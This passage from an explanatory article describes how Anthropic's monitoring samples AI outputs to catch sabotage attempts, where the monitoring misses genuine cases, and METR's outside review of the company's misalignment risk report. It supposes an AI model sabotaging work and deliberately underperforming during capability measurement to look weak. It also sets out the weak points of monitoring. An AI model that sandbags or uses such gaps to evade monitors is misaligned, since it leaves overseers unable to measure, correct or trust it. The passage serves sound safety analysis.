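| Remaining tool use through the programming interface | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All traffic, as an extra check | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because Anthropic samples single outputs, and an attempt spread over many outputs is more likely to be sampled. They also assume that every sampled attempt is recognized, which understates the problem. The second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's own tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases.

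Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from very low to low, a change it attributes to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. It kept the low rating for its next model, Claude Fable 5.1. thezvi is inclined to call the risk medium.

### METR's review

METR published an outside assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of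 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

Both sides arrive at "low", but their disagreement about the reasons has practical consequences. An agent that couldn't carry out a complex sabotage even with nobody watching has a low *s* whatever it wants, and a company can rely on this without knowing how many attempts its auditors have missed. But this assurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and a model that wanted to look weak might underperform when the company measured its abilities. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.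 A clean record would not make up for losing this assurance, because the new model would start with no record, and METR doubts that the methods for building one would detect a problem.
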